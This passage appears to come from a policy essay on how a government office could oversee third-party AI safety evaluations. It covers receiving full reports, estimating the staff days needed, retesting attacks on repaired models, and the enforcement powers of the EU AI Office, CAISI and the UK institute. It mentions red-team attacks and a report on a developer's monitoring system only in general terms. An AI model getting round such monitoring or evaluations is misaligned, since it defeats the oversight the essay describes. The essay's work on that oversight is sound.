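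The office should also receive every report in full. One official could read the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring system in a day or two and judge whether the public summary was fair. If each of eight developers had two evaluations a year, and two officials each spent three days comparing the full and public versions of each report, the work would take 96 days of staff time, less than half of one person's year. The officials would need secure storage and a legal duty of confidentiality, but they would not need access to the models.

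Comparing two versions of a report cannot show that the evaluator got the facts right, so the office would still have to repeat a sample of the tests. That sample should include tests of repairs, because the evaluators may leave before the company makes them. The office could ask the same evaluators to return for a day to repeat the original attack and try a few variations, in case the company has blocked only the exact method in the report.

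Finally, somebody has to act on the results. An embedded evaluator who learns that a developer skipped a safety test, but cannot publish the finding, could tell the office if the contract or the law allows it. The EU's AI Office could then formally question the developer and fine it for a false answer, while CAISI and the UK institute could only ask. Private evaluators cannot fine a company or withdraw its model from the market, so even if others do all the testing, the office needs enough staff to understand a report and defend a decision based on it.
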